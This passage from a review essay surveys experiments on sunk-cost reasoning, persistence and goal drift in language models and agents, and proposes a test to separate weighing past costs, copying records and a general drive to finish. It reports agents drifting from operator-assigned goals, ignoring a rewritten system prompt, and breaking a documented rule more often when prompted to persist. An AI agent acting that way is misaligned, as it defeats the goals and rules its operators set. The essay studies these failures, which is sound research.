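In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model, versions of a task that the organizational psychologist Barry Staw devised in 1976. Staw found that people put the most new money into a failing division when they had chosen that division themselves. He called this escalation of commitment.

In the version closest to Staw's, o4-mini played a finance executive who gave $10 million to one of two divisions of a company. It then learned how the division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. In half of the 2,000 runs, a predecessor had made the first investment. On average, the division that had received the first $10 million got the following amounts:

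| Who chose the division | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

The model moved money away from failing divisions, and slightly more so when it had chosen the division itself. This is the opposite of what Staw found in people. But the amount already spent was $10 million in every run, so the experiment shows how o4-mini responded to being responsible for the spending. It doesn't show whether the amount mattered.

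Barkett and colleagues next had o4-mini advise a vice president who had made the first investment alone. When the division had done badly and he wanted to put more money into it, the model supported him in none of 500 runs. The other results are hard to interpret. When the division had done well and he wanted to move money out of it, Barkett and colleagues report 85.8% support but describe it once as support for his move and once as support for escalation, which would have meant keeping the money in the division.

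Barkett and colleagues then had two copies of the model discuss the decision after bad results. They report escalation in 46.2% of runs when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when the two decided as equals. These figures need checking, because the same two numbers also appear as the average shares of money that went to one division. The overall average share is listed as 48.7%, but two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would have an overall average of about 73%. Their statistical test also uses an expected count of about 68 cases of escalation in each group if the arrangement makes no difference, but the reported rates imply about 182.

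In the last experiment, o4-mini did favor a failing division. It played a vice president who had championed the division for over two decades and now had $50 million to allocate. The character was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay, feared losing the job and held stock options tied to the division. Across 2,000 runs, the division got 69% of the money on average, and at least 60% in more than 97% of runs.

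Barkett and colleagues compare this with an even split, but they didn't test a character with no history in the division. The stock options alone give the vice president a future reason to support the division, like the manager who would lose a promotion by canceling a project. They also asked the model to consider the choice as a leader facing sunk costs, so its answer may have been a prediction of what such a person would do. A better test would give the character equal stock options in both divisions and remove the two decades of loyalty from half of the prompts.

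### Persisting in a game

A scenario usually calls for only one or two decisions, but *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence over many decisions, using a game that Eleanor Holton and colleagues designed for people. The player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish and earns a point for each full net. On every turn the game offers a different quantity of each animal. Choosing the same animal again adds to the net, while choosing another one discards the earlier catch. The offers sometimes change sharply, so abandoning a half-full net can be worthwhile.

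A half-full net is real progress, so a good player should take it into account. Molinaro and colleagues accounted for this progress by searching through possible future moves to calculate the value of abandoning each net. They then estimated how large the advantage of switching had to be before a player was equally likely to stay or switch. This threshold is zero for a perfect player, positive for one that persists too long, and negative for one that switches too soon.

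| Player | Advantage needed to switch | Nets filled | Took the best alternative after leaving a poor goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.63 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 38.95 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.08 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.67 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.07 | 82% |

Each model played 40 games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't in the table because it changed animals in only 10 games, and only once in each, which was too rare for an estimate. Centaur, which its developers had trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, switched too often. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people, but it may have seen Holton and her colleagues' published data in training.

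The game measures how long players persist but doesn't show why. A player could value its catch because of the effort it spent, misjudge later offers, or merely repeat its last choice. Experimenters could test the first explanation by giving some players a half-full net at the start. If players give up this free catch more readily than an equal one they collected themselves, they are honoring their past effort.

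Another game in the same paper suggests that some models simply repeat themselves. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe. Each potion had at most 24 possible recipes, so a player that kept trying new ones would eventually find the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, but only 7% of its attempts succeeded, about as many as with random guessing. Unlike a player with a half-full net, it would not have lost any progress by switching. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the structure of the task, the model's success rate rose to 45%, though it still repeated its goal 96% of the time.

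### Records of dead-end work

AI agents can normally see a record of their earlier actions when they choose the next one. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a record of unproductive work keeps an agent following the wrong lead. Their agents searched small collections of documents about fictional people and events. In one task, the agent had to find which organization the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. A trail of four documents leads to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. A separate trail starts with the event's organizing committee and leads to Meridian Analytics, which is irrelevant to the question.

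Xiao and Yu gave each agent a record of 10 searches along the wrong trail, formatted as the agent's own work. The agent could then search or open documents 12 more times. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as having switched if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

A long record can affect a model whatever it contains, so Xiao and Yu also tested agents with a record of nearly the same length that showed ten searches for neutral documents. Without any record, all nine models switched in every run. With the neutral record, eight still did, and Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs. Compared with the neutral record, the dead-end record reduced switching in eight of the nine models. Qwen3-Next's rate fell by 63.5 points to 23.5%, a drop that the length of the record can't explain. The rates of the other seven fell by between 3.6 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 17.4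 points (GLM-5), including a 15-point drop for Claude Opus 5. MiniMax M2.5 still switched in every run.

If agents stay on the wrong trail because they value their own effort, they should be more likely to stay when the effort was theirs. Xiao and Yu gave agents a short summary of the dead-end searches and described the work as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in any model. If anything, Qwen3-Next switched less often when the work was someone else's. This is evidence against the idea that agents want to redeem their own effort. They might still care about other people's efforts, which Kelly thinks can also be reasonable, but the result is also what we would expect if agents respond to what a record contains regardless of who produced it.

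Some of the effect may come from obedience or a mistake. After the dead-end record, the prompt included an instruction to continue "from where you left off", which an obedient agent might take to mean staying on the trail. An agent might also mistake Meridian Analytics for the answer and stop searching. It would then count as not having switched, even though it wasn't persisting with the trail.

Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version in which the agents did the early work themselves. They rigged the first five searches to favor the wrong trail, then let the agents search freely. Many runs ended before a free search. Among the runs that reached one, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched 49% of the time and every other model at least 77% of the time, with Qwen3-Next switching in 24 of 25. These runs may not be typical, but they raise the possibility that Qwen3-Next switches much more readily after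 doing the work itself than after being given a record that someone else wrote.

A history of failure can also make an agent perform worse in general. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and added one to three failed actions to their records. The added actions changed nothing in the household and used up none of the agents' remaining moves. The agents' success rate still fell by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than it did with neutral text of the same length. Deleting one real failure from the record raised the success rate by 2 to 2.5 points. An agent with a long record of failures may therefore miss a better path because it is choosing badly, even if it has no attachment to its current path.

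### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

In a written scenario, the model reads that someone has spent the money, and usually how good the prospects are, and then has to apply a common textbook rule. An agent in the middle of a task first has to notice that there is a choice to make. Nobody told Xiao and Yu's agents that the organizing committee was the wrong lead, or how many searches the right one would take.

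An agent's work record shows how much effort it has spent, but it also gives the model examples. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, so a record of ten searches about a committee can make an eleventh more likely. A one-sentence note that the agent has made ten searches conveys the same effort but gives the model much less to copy. A model could therefore give excellent advice about the sunk costs of Concorde and still keep repeating an unsuccessful search of its own.

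The record may also be an agent's only evidence of why it chose a trail, but when a scenario states the odds, the agent has nothing to infer.

Scenarios can also make a model look more attached to past spending than it is. When o4-mini was playing a desperate vice president, it gave most of the company's money to a failing division. We can't infer from this whether it would do the same with a user's money without that role.

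### When the agent's goal changes

Agents may also need to depart from their earlier actions because their goal has changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) reported some of the first measurements of this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They studied goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the agent's context, assigned a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now several generations old.

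The researchers first pressured the agents with emails and news articles that favored the opposite goal. If an agent would normally invest 80% of its budget in line with its goal but invested only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits. Telling the agents to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other one greatly reduced drift.

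In another test, the agents' overall goal was to minimize emissions, but the prompt told them to maximize profits until the fund reached a certain size. They then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, buy shares in low-emission companies and sell their high-emission ones. The prompt had included this switch from the start, so a resolute agent should have made it just as readily as one that chose afresh. The money in the old shares wasn't sunk either, since the agents could sell them.

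Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 quarters of trading, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. All the models were worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones. Without pressure, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely in line with the new goal, but it kept more of its old shares the longer the profit phase had lasted.

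A longer profit phase put more text between the instructions and the moment when the agent had to follow them, but this distance explains little of the drift. Arike and colleagues tested it by replacing the phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token over and over. The message caused much less drift than real trading on every measure except Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell.

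They then tested whether the agents were copying patterns in the record. They kept the messages the agent had received during the profit phase but replaced its replies with random strings. The more of these replies an agent saw, the higher its drift score. This suggests copying, but an agent that answered with random strings couldn't use the trading tools, so it would get the maximum score whatever its goal. The result shows that agents can pick up a way of responding from their record, which isn't quite the same as continuing to pursue profit. Arike and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive, partly because most of the correlations with the original drift scores weren't statistically significant.

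*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests with newer models. Under pressure alone, all of them kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. When the task included a planned switch, this time from reducing emissions to maximizing profits, the models recognized when to change, and most then drifted little, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted more.

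The newer models did much worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini carry out the emissions phase and the first ten steps after the switch, then gave its record to a newer model. When the emissions phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. Most of the others identified the new goal and invested new money to serve it, but didn't sell the environmental shares they had inherited.

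Unclear instructions may explain part of this behavior. In a related test, GPT-5-mini followed its goal imperfectly after a takeover when the prompt didn't mention existing shares, but consistently when the prompt specified that the budget included them. However, the prompt in the takeover test with a planned switch also specified this, so a clear instruction wasn't enough for most models.

Recovery depended on the task too. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the patients in an emergency room, with the assigned goal of putting insured patients first. When models took over from GPT-4o mini with a planned switch, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Recovery was easier here, perhaps partly because an agent can reorder a queue without selling anything it already holds.

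In the takeover tests, the newer models inherited another model's actions. In a further test, each model pursued profit itself for 15 steps before Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to tell it to lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually switched.

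Nobody told the models that the prompt had changed. As far as a model could tell, it had spent 15 steps disobeying a demand for lower emissions, possibly for a good reason. The user who asks for format Z after 70 conversions to format Y makes the change much clearer. We can therefore learn less from these results about how models respond to an openly announced change of goal.

### Weighing past costs, copying or persisting

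An agent may continue a task because it gives weight to sunk costs, because it copies its earlier actions, or because it tends to finish tasks in general. Developers encourage this last tendency because it helps agents with long projects. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. Prompts that encouraged persistence raised the share of runs with violations from 29.2% to 58.3%.

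An agent disposed to finish tasks would continue even if it had spent nothing. Developers can produce this disposition with prompts or training. They can also train against it, as Thornley and his colleagues did with programs that learned to choose short and long runs equally often. But this disposition alone can't explain why the same model switched less after dead-end searches than after neutral ones, since its training was the same in both cases.

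So far there is more evidence for copying than for weighing past costs. Copying could explain why Xiao and Yu's agents stayed on the wrong trail whoever had followed it before, why newer models took on GPT-4o mini's drift, and why Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept trying for the same potion. By contrast, Bose found no effect of a past investment on gpt-oss-120B, and o4-mini gave less to a failing division when it had chosen the division itself. The fishing game fits either explanation. A direct test would have to vary the amount spent while keeping the agent's earlier actions the same, which none of these experiments did.

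Such a test could put an agent at a point like node 3 of the firm's tree, with a half-finished job worth 25 to complete and an alternative worth 30. The experimenter would tell the agent both values, so that it didn't have to guess its prospects from the work already done. The agent would also know that a coin toss had decided which job it started and how much the work so far had cost, so it couldn't treat the expense as evidence that the job was a good idea. The experimenter could then vary the expense and the record separately.

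| Change | If the agent weighs past costs | If it copies earlier actions | If it has a general disposition to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the past cost from $1 to $1,000, with the same recorded actions | Finishes more often | No change | No change |
| Replace the recorded actions with a one-line summary and neutral text of the same length | No change | Finishes less often | No change |
| Remove the cost and the record, and give the agent the half-finished job for free | Finishes less often | Finishes less often | No change |

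All three could operate at once, so the experimenter should also measure how strong each is. One way is to raise the value of the alternative until the agent is equally likely to finish or switch, as in the fishing game. Suppose the agent reaches that point at 27 when it gets the half-finished job for free. The extra 2 would then reflect a general disposition to finish. If a record of ten actions that cost nothing raised the figure to 30, the additional 3 would be due to copying. If the same ten actions had cost 60 and the figure rose to 36, the further 6 would mean that the agent gives each unit of past cost a weight of 0.1.

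Another version could separate honoring sunk costs from honoring a plan. The agent would adopt a budget cap at the outset, like the firm's cap of 80, that would require it to stop before finishing. The task should also look like ordinary work, since naming a famous experiment was enough to change gpt-oss-120B's behavior in Bose's conformity test.

The same approach would work for a change of goal. After announcing the new goal, the experimenter would give some agents an old portfolio with the record of trades that built it, and give others the same portfolio without the record. If only the agents with the record kept the old shares, they would probably be copying the old trades. Developers might then be able to help by removing old actions from the record when they change an agent's goal. If both groups kept the shares, removing the record wouldn't help, and the experimenter would have to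 find out whether the agents were reluctant to sell or hadn't understood that they should.
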